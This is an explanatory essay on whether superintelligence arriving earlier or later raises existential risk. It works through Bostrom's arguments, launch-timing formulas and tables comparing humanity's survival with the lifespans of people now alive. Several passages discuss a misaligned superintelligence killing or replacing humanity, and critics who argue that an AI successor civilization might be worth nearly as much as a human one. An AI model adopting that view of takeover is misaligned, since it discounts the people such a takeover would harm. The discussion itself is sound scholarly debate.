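# Early or Late Superintelligence: How the Timing of Arrival Changes the Risk

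## What it means for superintelligence to arrive early or late

Superintelligence is an AI system that would far exceed the best humans in practically every intellectual field, from scientific research to social skill. No such system exists yet. People who expect one have long debated how much it matters whether it arrives before or after safety researchers have done their work. Some think preparation time affects the outcome more than anything else. Others think the outcome is largely fixed, either because nobody can change when superintelligence arrives or because changing it would make little difference.

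Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at human level, and most writers treat it as the stage before superintelligence. The 2022 essay *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also uses the term transformative AI for AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is based on AI's effects, so a system could qualify without being superintelligent.

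Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or humanity intend. Interpretability, a branch of safety research, tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A developer who wants an aligned superintelligence must work out how to align it as well as how to build it, so a careless developer who skips alignment may finish sooner. The 2022 essay compares this to nuclear fusion. Engineers had the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, but controlled fusion still does not generate electricity.

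The outcome to avoid is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) define it more narrowly as a catastrophe that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to roughly zero. A permanent dictatorship under which people led tolerable lives would meet only the first definition.

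Superintelligence could also bring benefits that give people reason to want it soon. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) describe machines that could replace almost all human labour, speed up medicine and perhaps stop ageing from limiting how long people live. They also think it plausible that the risk of AI-induced destruction would not be very small. The timing question is difficult because both the benefits and the risk have to be considered.

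### Early by the calendar and early for safety

Superintelligence can arrive early in two senses. The first is by calendar date, where 2028 is early and 2060 is late. The second is relative to safety readiness, which is how far safety knowledge and practice meet what the arriving system requires. In this sense, superintelligence arrives early if nobody yet knows how to align that kind of system, whatever the year. Readiness can improve through research, which adds to what people know, or through a design that is easier to inspect, which reduces what they need to know.

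*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Those guesses give the following risks from the arrival itself for two arrival dates, with and without alignment research after 2022.

| Date of arrival | Alignment research continues | Alignment research stops in 2022 |
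|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 42% | 50% |
| 2040 | 32% | 50% |

Without research, ten more years do not reduce the risk, as the right-hand column shows. An arrival in 2040 after no research is worse than one in 2030 after eight years of it. If researchers worked at twice the pace, the 2030 figure would fall to 34%, close to what a further decade at the ordinary pace would achieve. These figures are not forecasts; the essay calls its estimates very uncertain, and the steady one-point decline is another guess. Progress might slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, or speed up as more people join and the models they study become more like the final system.

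The values in the right-hand column could also change for reasons unrelated to alignment research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped the debate, suggested that later generations might cooperate better across borders and reason better about risk. If cooperation and reasoning get worse instead, we should expect the values to rise.

Bostrom also gave a reason to doubt that calendar time matters in itself. If a device accelerated everything, including safety research, superintelligence would arrive sooner, but people would have learned just as much by then and the outcome would be the same. In his view, the outcome depends on how much intellectual progress people have made on controlling the system by the time it arrives, and on the skill of those who must apply it.

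A recent proposal shows what a distant date with much preparation might look like. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this delay but does not claim it will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems superintelligence poses. That is true only if somebody uses the time to prepare. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. AI companies would open everything except their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) so that outsiders could check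 their work. Without those activities, the scenario would belong in the bottom right of the table.

### Takeoff speed, forecasts and personal plans

People often confuse when superintelligence will arrive with related questions, such as takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, contrasts a hard takeoff, a swift and radical break in history, with a soft takeoff, which happens gradually and produces relatively stable machines. Either could begin in 2030 or 2060. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) produces one forecast for when AI reaches each milestone and another for takeoff.

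*Plan A* both delays superintelligence and slows its development. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote it, told Axios that development would take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Even if the scenario is safer, that alone doesn't show whether the later date or the slower development is the reason. The date may well affect the speed, for instance if unused hardware accumulates during a halt, but evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

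When superintelligence will arrive is a different question from when it would be best for it to arrive, so a person can consistently expect it in 2028 and prefer 2045. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* criticizes most earlier research for addressing only the first question and treating the date as fixed. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project revised its forecasting model. The Japanese technology editor Isshiki (一色) reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* that the new central dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, about four years later than before. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change in the coding date to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could automate all coding. The revision did not change how dangerous a superintelligence arriving in 2027 would be.

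Forecasts, usually called "timelines", also mislead when people compare dates for different events. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that forecasters often predict different milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which the AI Futures Project defines as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the project's December 2025 model, that milestone comes roughly three years before superintelligence.

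The most likely arrival date is not always the best one to prepare for. As the 2022 essay notes, safety research on current machine-learning methods is more likely to apply to a superintelligence that arrives soon. Someone who thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in 2040 could reasonably spend the next two years preparing for 2028, because today's methods would still be in use then. Mowshowitz rejects plans that would take too long if superintelligence arrived in 2027, and also plans that have no fallback if it doesn't. A person can accept all of this without taking a view on which arrival date would be safer.

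### Transition risk and state risk

Transition risk is the one-off probability that the arrival of superintelligence is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom called it "step risk". The first launch of a new rocket carries a similar risk on a small scale. The danger comes during a few minutes of flight, so another month on the pad does not add to it, though engineers may use the month to find a faulty valve.

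State risk is danger that accumulates each year humanity goes without the protection an aligned superintelligence could give. Nuclear war is the usual example. If the chance of war is a constant *p* per year, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. An illustrative *p* of 1% gives about 10% over ten years and nearly 40% over fifty. The chance of a nuclear war that amounts to an existential catastrophe is far smaller. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 1,000 per century.

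*State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, explains that a state risk is always some reason to leave the dangerous state sooner, while a transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay, which depends on whether waiting would make that particular transition safer. The entry also infers that most existential risk comes from transitions, since human-made risks are far greater in total than natural ones. That inference is loose, because the risk of nuclear war is human-made but accumulates year by year, just as the risk of an asteroid strike does.

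Creating superintelligence carries the transition risk, but an aligned system could then remove most of the state risk by, for example, deflecting asteroids or keeping the peace between nuclear powers. Total risk would jump when superintelligence arrives and then stop growing, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the system prevents any others. Delay can make the jump smaller if researchers use the time well, but it also prolongs exposure to the state risk, so the case for waiting depends on which effect is larger.

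This picture assumes that the arrival is a single event. Bostrom described the creation of superintelligence as a step risk, provided that takeoff is fast. If takeoff lasted ten years, people would live for much of that time alongside very capable systems that might not be aligned, and the danger would begin to accumulate as a state risk does.

### Where the question came from

The question of whether a later arrival is better goes back to chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He started from an objection scientists often raise against restrictions on research, that if a technology is possible, somebody will develop it anyway. Bostrom granted for the sake of argument that humanity will eventually develop every important technology, but argued that it would still matter when a technology appears, who develops it and under what circumstances.

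From this he drew the principle of differential technological development, which recommends slowing dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up those that protect against it. The principle concerns the relative speed of the two kinds of technology. A government that funded more interpretability research and changed nothing else would be following it, and would improve readiness even if the arrival date stayed the same.

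Bostrom's chapter also contains an argument for hurrying. A well-made superintelligence could protect humanity from advanced nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules), but nanotechnology could not protect humanity from a superintelligence. So if both are coming, it is better to get superintelligence first and face one danger than to face both in succession. Bostrom recognized that this argument assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. But he thought the risk would probably fall over several decades, mainly because researchers would have more time to work out how to control such a system, and he considered this a very strong reason against an extremely early arrival.

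*Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of the chapter, applies the same reasoning to computer hardware. Faster chips bring machine intelligence sooner and let developers build it with less understanding, so faster hardware progress is probably bad. This conclusion rests on the impersonal view, in which everyone who might ever exist matters. If only people who already exist matter, as in the person-affecting view, there is a case for speed, because many of them will die within the century unless advanced technology saves them. Bostrom (2026) returns to the question from the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

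### The pace of AI and the forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasters moved towards earlier dates during 2026. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, tracks each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) warned that its current tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. In August the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. After METR released a report from inside Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published an update on 10 November, predicting in its title that the intelligence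 explosion, a rapid run of AI improving AI, will probably happen in 2027 after all. Mowshowitz put the chance of an AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Older surveys of experts gave later dates and differed widely. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* cites two on "high-level machine intelligence", which the first, from 2014, defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. That survey gave a 50% chance of it by 2040, and the other gave a 50% chance by 2066.

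## Waiting and hurrying when humanity's survival is what counts

On the impersonal view, the losses from delay include all the people who would have lived if advanced technology had come sooner. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Nick Bostrom argues that very advanced technology could sustain an enormous population of happy people across the accessible universe, so every year without it means a great many good lives that never happen. He still concludes that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total welfare, should care much more about whether humanity ever settles the universe than about when.

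The length of the future explains why. Suppose a settled universe could support good lives for a billion years, and each year is worth the same. A year's delay then loses a billionth of the total. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds a hundredth of the total in expectation, or ten million years' worth. A fifty-year delay would make up for its loss if it raised the chance of survival by one part in twenty million. According to *Astronomical waste*, an online reference entry, later authors often use Bostrom's phrase for what extinction would lose, whereas he meant what delay would lose. The confusion matters because, on these figures, the two losses differ so much in size.

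But the argument holds only if the future is long. Harris's *Summary* condenses a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that a high level of existential risk weakens the case for trying to reduce it. Surviving this century gains us little if every later century is just as dangerous. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, civilization would last a thousand years on average, not a billion. So the vast future is at stake only if superintelligence, or something else, brings the yearly risk close to zero and keeps it there.

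### A model of when to launch

If lost time hardly counts, the main reason not to delay is that something else may destroy humanity first. A simple model weighs that danger against the benefit of waiting. Humanity faces a constant yearly risk of extinction, λ (lambda), from causes other than superintelligence, and can launch a superintelligence whenever it chooses. The system has a probability *r* of being misaligned, in which case everyone dies. Otherwise it is aligned and ends all other dangers for good. Safety research reduces *r* at a constant proportional rate of *k* per year. The only aim is to survive both the wait and the launch.

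The chance of surviving a wait of *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). If today's transition risk is *r*₀, the risk after *t* years is *r*₀e^(−*kt*), and the launch succeeds with probability 1 − *r*. The chance of surviving both is the product:

e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *r*)

Waiting a little longer changes both factors. The first shrinks at the rate λ. The second grows by *kr* a year, which is a relative gain of *kr*/(1 − *r*). Waiting therefore pays as long as

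*kr*/(1 − *r*) > λ

Since *r* keeps falling, the left-hand side falls too, and at some point it meets λ. Rearranging the equation at that point gives the risk at which humanity should launch:

launch threshold = λ/(λ + *k*)

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) credits this condition, which weighs safety gains against exposure, to Binder (2021) and Bostrom. The starting risk, *r*₀, does not affect the threshold, only how long humanity must wait to reach it, which is ln(*r*₀/threshold)/*k* years.

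The table assumes a background risk of 0.1% a year and a starting transition risk of 50%. Its figures are calculated from the formulas and are not forecasts.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Risk at launch | Length of wait | Chance of surviving both wait and launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.14% | 8 years | 99% |
| 10% | about 1% | 38 years | 95% |
| 1% | 9% | 170 years | 77% |

Launching at once would give a 50% chance, so waiting improves the odds greatly in every row. When research is slower, humanity waits longer and still launches a more dangerous system, because removing the last few points of risk would take so long that the added background danger would outweigh the gain. The longest wait, about 230 years, comes when transition risk falls by roughly a third of a percent a year. With slower progress than that, the wait shortens, and if the risk falls by 0.1% a year or less, the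 threshold reaches 50% and there is no point in waiting.

Two people can disagree strongly about how dangerous superintelligence would be now and still recommend similar dates. If risk falls by 10% a year, someone who puts today's risk at 90% should wait about 43 years, only five or six more than someone who puts it at 50%. Disagreement about *k* changes the recommended date much more.

Unfortunately, nobody knows *k*. Gan treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown in his own model, and notes that nobody has measured it by how much danger it averts. When he fits it to the AI Futures Project's judgments, a company that put all its computing power into safety research would halve the danger every 2.9 months. At that pace, the wait from a 50% risk would be under three years. The difference between three years and 170 comes entirely from assumptions about research productivity.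 The model also assumes that danger falls with time at all.

Two conclusions follow from the same condition whatever path *r* takes. First, waiting is always better while the chance of a successful launch rises by more than λ a year in absolute terms, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and so its relative gain is never smaller than its absolute gain. Second, if the background risk never falls below some positive level, humanity should eventually launch however dangerous the system remains, because it will otherwise die of something else. This harsh conclusion depends on a background danger that no other policy can remove.

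### Launching out of fear

The right λ depends on who is deciding. For humanity as a whole, it is the yearly risk of extinction, but a government also cares about its own survival, and a nuclear war could destroy the government without ending the species. Suppose a government puts the risk of being destroyed this way at 1% a year. If transition risk falls by 10% a year, the government's threshold is about 9%, so it launches after 17 years instead of 38. Humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch drops from 95% to 90%. People in every other country share the extra risk, though launching earlier mainly protects one state.

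A rival's progress can produce the same haste. The standard theory of investment under uncertainty predicts that decision-makers will wait when uncertainty is extreme. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, observes that the United States and China are instead accelerating their AI investment, even though both acknowledge that misaligned AGI could cause a global catastrophe. He explains this with a game in which each state tries to reach AGI first. In the model above, the government fears a constant outside danger rather than a rival, but both models lead to a launch at a risk that humanity as a whole should refuse.

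This means that safety research can bring a dangerous launch forward. Suppose transition risk is 12%, too high even for the frightened government, and someone publishes a technique that cuts it to 8%. The government now launches immediately, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was close to 1%.

If nobody had published the technique, ordinary research would have brought the risk down to the government's threshold in about three years anyway, and the government would have launched then at slightly worse odds. Publication can therefore do harm, but only if those three years would have changed something else. The two powers might have signed a treaty, or a more cautious developer might have taken the lead. Someone who wants to keep a safety technique secret needs a reason to expect such a change, not just the possibility of a reckless launch.

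### Which other dangers could justify hurrying

For humanity, λ depends on estimates of everything else that might destroy it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes these estimates from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and compares them with a guess that alignment research removes one percentage point of AI risk a year. The yearly averages below follow from Ord's figures for a century.

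| Source of existential risk | Chance per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural causes | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 | 0.034% |
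| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |

The risks in the first five rows add up to about 0.003% a year, about three hundred times less than the assumed gain from a year of alignment research. By the essay's calculation, if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without accumulating much risk. Asteroids and even nuclear war are therefore poor reasons to hurry, at least when extinction is what counts.

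The last three rows, by contrast, combine to about 8% over the century if they are independent, close to Ord's 10% for AI. Only a few states have ever had nuclear weapons, but synthetic biology could eventually let almost anyone start a catastrophe, and preventing that might take universal surveillance or far better global coordination. An aligned superintelligence might help humanity survive these dangers. Whether delay helps or hurts depends on these technologies because they make up nearly all of the non-AI risk. The essay concludes that hurrying might reduce total risk if they are more dangerous than AI or becoming more so, and that delay is better if they are less dangerous or in decline.

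Comparing the two totals overstates the case for hurrying. A one-year delay should be judged by how much danger that year adds and how much it removes. Spread evenly over a century, the dangers in the last three rows add less than 0.09% a year, only about a tenth of the one-point gain. According to the essay, developers should speed up if a year without superintelligence adds more than about 1% risk. In the launch model the limit is higher, and waiting is worthwhile until other dangers reach about 2% a year. When a launch has a 50% chance of success, a one-point improvement is a relative gain of 2%, and a pandemic that ends humanity during the wait destroys only a half-chance of a good future.

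Other dangers would have to be far greater than these figures assume for hurrying to be the better choice. Fifty years of research at one point a year would remove the whole risk from AI, so launching at once is the better gamble only if humanity has less than an even chance of surviving those fifty years. Even if the whole 8% fell within the next four years, humanity would still have a 92% chance of getting through, and could then wait for a much safer launch. In that case, launching first would make sense only if later research could never lower the AI risk by more than about four points. Somebody who expects cheap engineered pathogens very soon, and expects alignment research to achieve almost nothing, could reasonably favor hurrying. It is also possible to slow the dangerous biology directly, which would make waiting safer without taking any time away from alignment research.

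The best launch date also depends on how the risk falls over time. If it falls steadily by one percentage point a year, it is worth waiting the full fifty years on Ord's averages. If it fell by 2% of its current level each year, the first year would still remove one point, but each later year would remove less. With a background risk of 0.1%, the best launch would then come after about 117 years, with a transition risk of nearly 5%. Researchers would be choosing a date before they could tell which path they were on, because the two look identical in the first few years.

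### Faster growth and a shorter dangerous period

A constant background risk simplifies the mathematics but is hard to believe over a century. In a solo paper, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be living through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but is not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous at first. But *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that it can still be worth it, because society sooner becomes rich enough to prioritize safety and so spends fewer years at risk.

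The later paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner makes this precise. Let δ(*A*) be the yearly risk of catastrophe when technology is at level *A*. A society whose technology never regresses passes through each level once, and the risk it takes on there is δ(*A*) multiplied by the time it stays. Moving through a range of levels twice as fast halves the total risk from that range, even though the yearly risk may climb along the way. In one of their examples, the yearly risk is 0.1% and grows by 2% a year. Jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival, which is about 65% on their chosen numbers, by roughly 0.7 percentage points.

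None of this helps unless the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so a sensible planner gives up more consumption for safety. Risk therefore rises at first and then falls, as pollution does in some models of economic development. But if the value of extra consumption declines too slowly, the planner never gives up enough of it for safety, and catastrophe is certain in the long run.

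If wealth alone can bring down the background risk, the launch model no longer implies that humanity must eventually launch superintelligence, however high the transition risk. With a 65% chance of surviving without superintelligence, a launch with a transition risk above 35% is worse than never launching. The prospect of a safer world therefore strengthens the case for waiting to launch superintelligence, even though it supports faster growth in general.

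The paper's result covers an acceleration of all technology together, including whatever makes people safer, so it is not a case for building superintelligence sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show what can go wrong when protection doesn't speed up too. In their example, dangerous technology grows as (1 + *t*)^*n*, while protective measures that advance on a fixed schedule divide the danger by (1 + *t*)². With *n* at one half, cumulative risk is finite and humanity has about a 13% chance of survival. With *n* at one and a half, cumulative risk is infinite and survival is impossible. An AI company that speeds up capabilities while alignment research continues at its old pace is in much the same position.

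The result also concerns state risk, whereas superintelligence is mainly a transition risk. For transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed has an ambiguous effect. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster, developing it earlier leaves the total risk unchanged. If developing several at once is more dangerous than developing them in sequence, speed increases the risk. They go further in the abstract of the paper's December 2025 version, writing that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may be high. In a passage from that version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that the best rate can be finite but stays above zero as long as any state risk exists. A positive growth rate is compatible with delaying one particular technology.

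In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, a reader suggests that if growth stopped for a thousand years, the yearly danger should drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Whether this is right depends on how much danger comes from technologies that already exist. Nuclear arsenals, for example, would remain after research stopped, so the danger would not be zero. At Ord's 0.003% a year for existing threats, the risk over a thousand years would be about 3%, which is closer to the reader's intuition than to Aschenbrenner's warning about stagnation. At 0.1% a year, it would be 63%.

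Carl Shulman, quoted by another commenter in the same discussion, doubted the assumption in Aschenbrenner's model that the whole world sets safety policy as one collective decision, weighing consumption against danger. Governments compete, and each may accept a risk for fear that another will gain an advantage. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their stronger results need good policy, and that bad enough policy can reverse them. This limitation is serious for AI, because the argument that richer societies spend more on safety is weakest when they are racing each other.

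### Whether every survival is worth the same

The launch model gives every surviving world the same value and every extinct one none, so it ignores how good life would be for the survivors. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for the faster growth that transformative AI could bring. They find that a planner with a realistic aversion to risk would give up a great deal to reduce the danger, and might refuse to build such AI at all if the danger could not reach zero. The answer can reverse if people's wellbeing can rise without limit as they consume more, because a small chance of boundless abundance can then outweigh a large chance of extinction. If wellbeing has a ceiling, as their main case assumes, most of the possible gain comes from surviving, and the launch model's simplification does little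 harm.

A harder challenge comes from within utilitarianism. The usual case for delay is that extinction would destroy an astronomically valuable future and that delay makes extinction by AI less likely. Critics point out that an asteroid would end civilization, whereas a misaligned superintelligence that wiped out humanity might go on to settle the galaxy. A utilitarian who gives equal weight to all beings that can feel needs some reason to think that such a future would contain less welfare than a human one. Without that reason, the critics argue, the case for delay rests on a preference for the human species and not on utilitarian grounds.

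They accept that an AI takeover would be a disaster for the people alive when it happened. But early superintelligence could give those people decades more life, which is why Bostrom (2026) can find high risks acceptable when only their interests count.

In the launch model, the best time to launch depends on *v*, the value of a world that misaligned AIs inherit as a fraction of the value of a world with aligned ones. A failed launch loses only 1 − *v* of the future, so the launch threshold becomes λ/((λ + *k*)(1 − *v*)). Suppose again that the background risk is 0.1%, the transition risk starts at 50%, and progress is 10% a year, and that a background catastrophe would leave nothing of value. If the misaligned AIs' world is worth half as much as ours, humanity should wait about 31 years instead of 38. If it is worth nine-tenths as much, the wait is still about 16 years. Launching at once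 is best only when *v* exceeds roughly 98%. If the AIs' world contained so much suffering that it was as bad as ours would be good, the wait would grow to 44 years.

So the critics need to show that an AI civilization would be worth nearly as much as a human one in expectation, not just that it would have some value, or even a lot. They argue that we know almost nothing about such a civilization, which might turn out far better or far worse than ours, and so should favour neither. If our ignorance really is symmetrical in that way, the two civilizations have about the same expected value, and delay has almost no impersonal benefit.

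Defenders of delay reply that equality is a strong claim that nobody has supported with evidence. It is uncertain whether AIs would be conscious, and a world without consciousness would contain no welfare. The critics answer that many people who worry about AI risk accept functionalism, the theory that the right computations are enough for consciousness whatever they run on, and so should expect AIs to be conscious. That helps the critics' case, but conscious AIs could still be few or miserable. Defenders can also appeal to the goals AIs might have. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that beneficial goals are a tiny subset of all possible goals, and gives the example of a system built to count the digits of pi, which might cover the Earth with mines and power plants. Such a system would have no particular reason to create happy minds. This is some reason to think the average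 is well below equality, though a weaker one for AIs that learn from human writing and may pick up some human values.

Other defenders reject the demand for impartiality. They value human civilization and the many things humans care about, and they see no reason to be neutral between that and a civilization that killed everyone to replace it. Their position is coherent, but they concede the critics' narrower point by defending delay with a premise that a strict utilitarian does not share.

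## Waiting and hurrying when the people now alive are what counts

Roughly 170,000 people die every day. If an aligned superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, many of the people who die before it arrives would have lived far longer had it come sooner. The launch model leaves out these deaths because its only measure of success is whether humanity survives, and humanity survives when one generation dies of old age and another replaces it. On the person-affecting view, these deaths are the main harm of delay.

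Bostrom works out the consequences in his 2026 working paper. He leaves the impersonal view for later work, although most of his earlier writing on existential risk relied on it. He also keeps to what he calls mundane considerations, which most educated people would recognise, and excludes "arcane" ones such as alien civilizations, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation. He thinks the arcane ones matter, but that including them at the start would obscure some simpler points.

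Bostrom objects to other writers' comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because declining to build it would not keep people safe the way declining to play would. He compares people who decline to build it to a patient with advanced heart disease who goes without surgery. The patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up and leaves only months to live. Surgery might kill the patient at once or give them many more healthy years. It may be worth waiting for a better surgeon, but not for long.

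Bostrom directs the comparison partly at Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban on advanced AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). He replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. This is true of each person now alive, unless medicine finds another way to stop ageing. In a world without superintelligence, unlike after an extinction, people would leave children and grandchildren behind, but someone who takes the person-affecting view does not count that difference.

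### Launching now or never

The simplest version of Bostrom's model compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He assumes that without superintelligence, people now alive have 40 more years on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy at birth of 73 minus the median age of just over 30. He assumes that with an aligned superintelligence, everyone's chance of dying would stay at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

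Let *x* be the probability that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Since 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, a 1-in-35 chance of the longer life is worth as much, in expected years, as certainty of the shorter one.

The result depends heavily on whether superintelligence would stop ageing. Bostrom also considers a case where it adds only 20 years, so that people live 60 more years instead of 40. The limit then falls from 97% to 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

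Bostrom has told critics that reading the 97% as an acceptable level of risk would be highly misleading. The calculation shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under these assumptions. It leaves out how the benefits are distributed and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as their fiftieth. His later models add some of these factors, but he says that none of them supports a particular policy by itself.

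The 97% is a limit on the chance of extinction, not of misalignment. Bostrom suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could be even higher, perhaps 100%, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. But his models treat death as the worst outcome. A misaligned system might instead keep people alive in lasting misery, which would be worse than death, and a serious chance of that would lower the limit.

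### Choosing a launch date

In the second model, people can wait while safety research makes the launch less dangerous. The expected number of remaining years for someone alive today, if the launch comes after *t* years, is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

The first term is the time they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the years they would gain. The symbols have these meanings:

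- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- *r* is the rate of safety progress, which the launch model called *k*. If transition risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a yearly fall of 10% gives an *r* of about 0.105.

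Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to launch:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula also implies that people should stop waiting when the risk reaches (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), the highest level worth accepting. This threshold is almost the same as the launch model's, λ/(λ + *k*), but uses the yearly chance that a person dies instead of the yearly chance that humanity does. The small term *m*₁ is subtracted because the years people live during the wait also have value.

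The table compares the two models from a starting risk of 50%. The last column uses the same background extinction risk as before, 0.1% a year.

| Yearly fall in transition risk | Highest risk worth accepting for people now alive | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 4 years | 8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | 170 years |

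For people now alive, it is best to wait only briefly, or not at all, when risk falls either very slowly or very quickly. If a year of research lowers the risk by 1%, from 50% to 49.5%, the chance of a successful launch rises from 50% to 50.5%. That is a relative gain of 1%, but 2.5% of people die during the year, so waiting loses more than it gains. There is no reason to wait if risk falls by less than about 2.3% a year. If it falls by 50% a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but after four years so little risk remains that the deaths outweigh any further gain. Starting from a 50% risk, the longest worthwhile wait is just under ten years, when risk falls by about 8% a year.

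In the survival model, slow progress has the opposite effect unless it is extremely slow, because humanity loses little by waiting when its own yearly risk is only 0.1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to accept more. People now alive have a reason to wait for decades only when the starting risk is very high. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the formula gives a wait of about 31 years.

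The two aims, humanity's survival and longer lives for the people now alive, conflict sharply. If risk falls by 10% a year, humanity's chance of survival is highest with a 38-year wait. On Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would then live about 565 more years on average, and about 60% of them would die before the launch. An immediate launch at 50% risk would give them an average of 700 years, and a launch after nine years about 910. But launching after nine years would give humanity only an 81% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 95% if it waits 38 years.

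These waits are probably too short even for people now alive, because the model's death rate is too high for the near future. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, less than 0.8% of the world's roughly eight billion people. Bostrom's 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years but spreads the deaths evenly, whereas most people die when they are old. With the actual death rate, the wait at 10% progress would be about 20 years instead of nine. The best answer is between the two, because the death rate of people alive today will rise as they age.

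A medical breakthrough could lengthen the wait further. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching, because that wait would carry a lower risk of death than a ten-year wait does now. He says the breakthrough could come from ordinary medicine or from AI short of superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. Anyone who gives it a good chance should want to wait longer than his main results suggest.

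### What the extra years are worth

So far, every year of life has counted equally, however distant or good. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in steps. The next table shows how long it is best to wait when the risk starts at 50%. The first three rows follow from his formulas, and the last two are his own results.

| Assumption | 1% progress a year | 10% progress a year | 50% progress a year |
|---|---|---|---|
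| All years count equally | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% a year | 29 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Discounting, and life after launch twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
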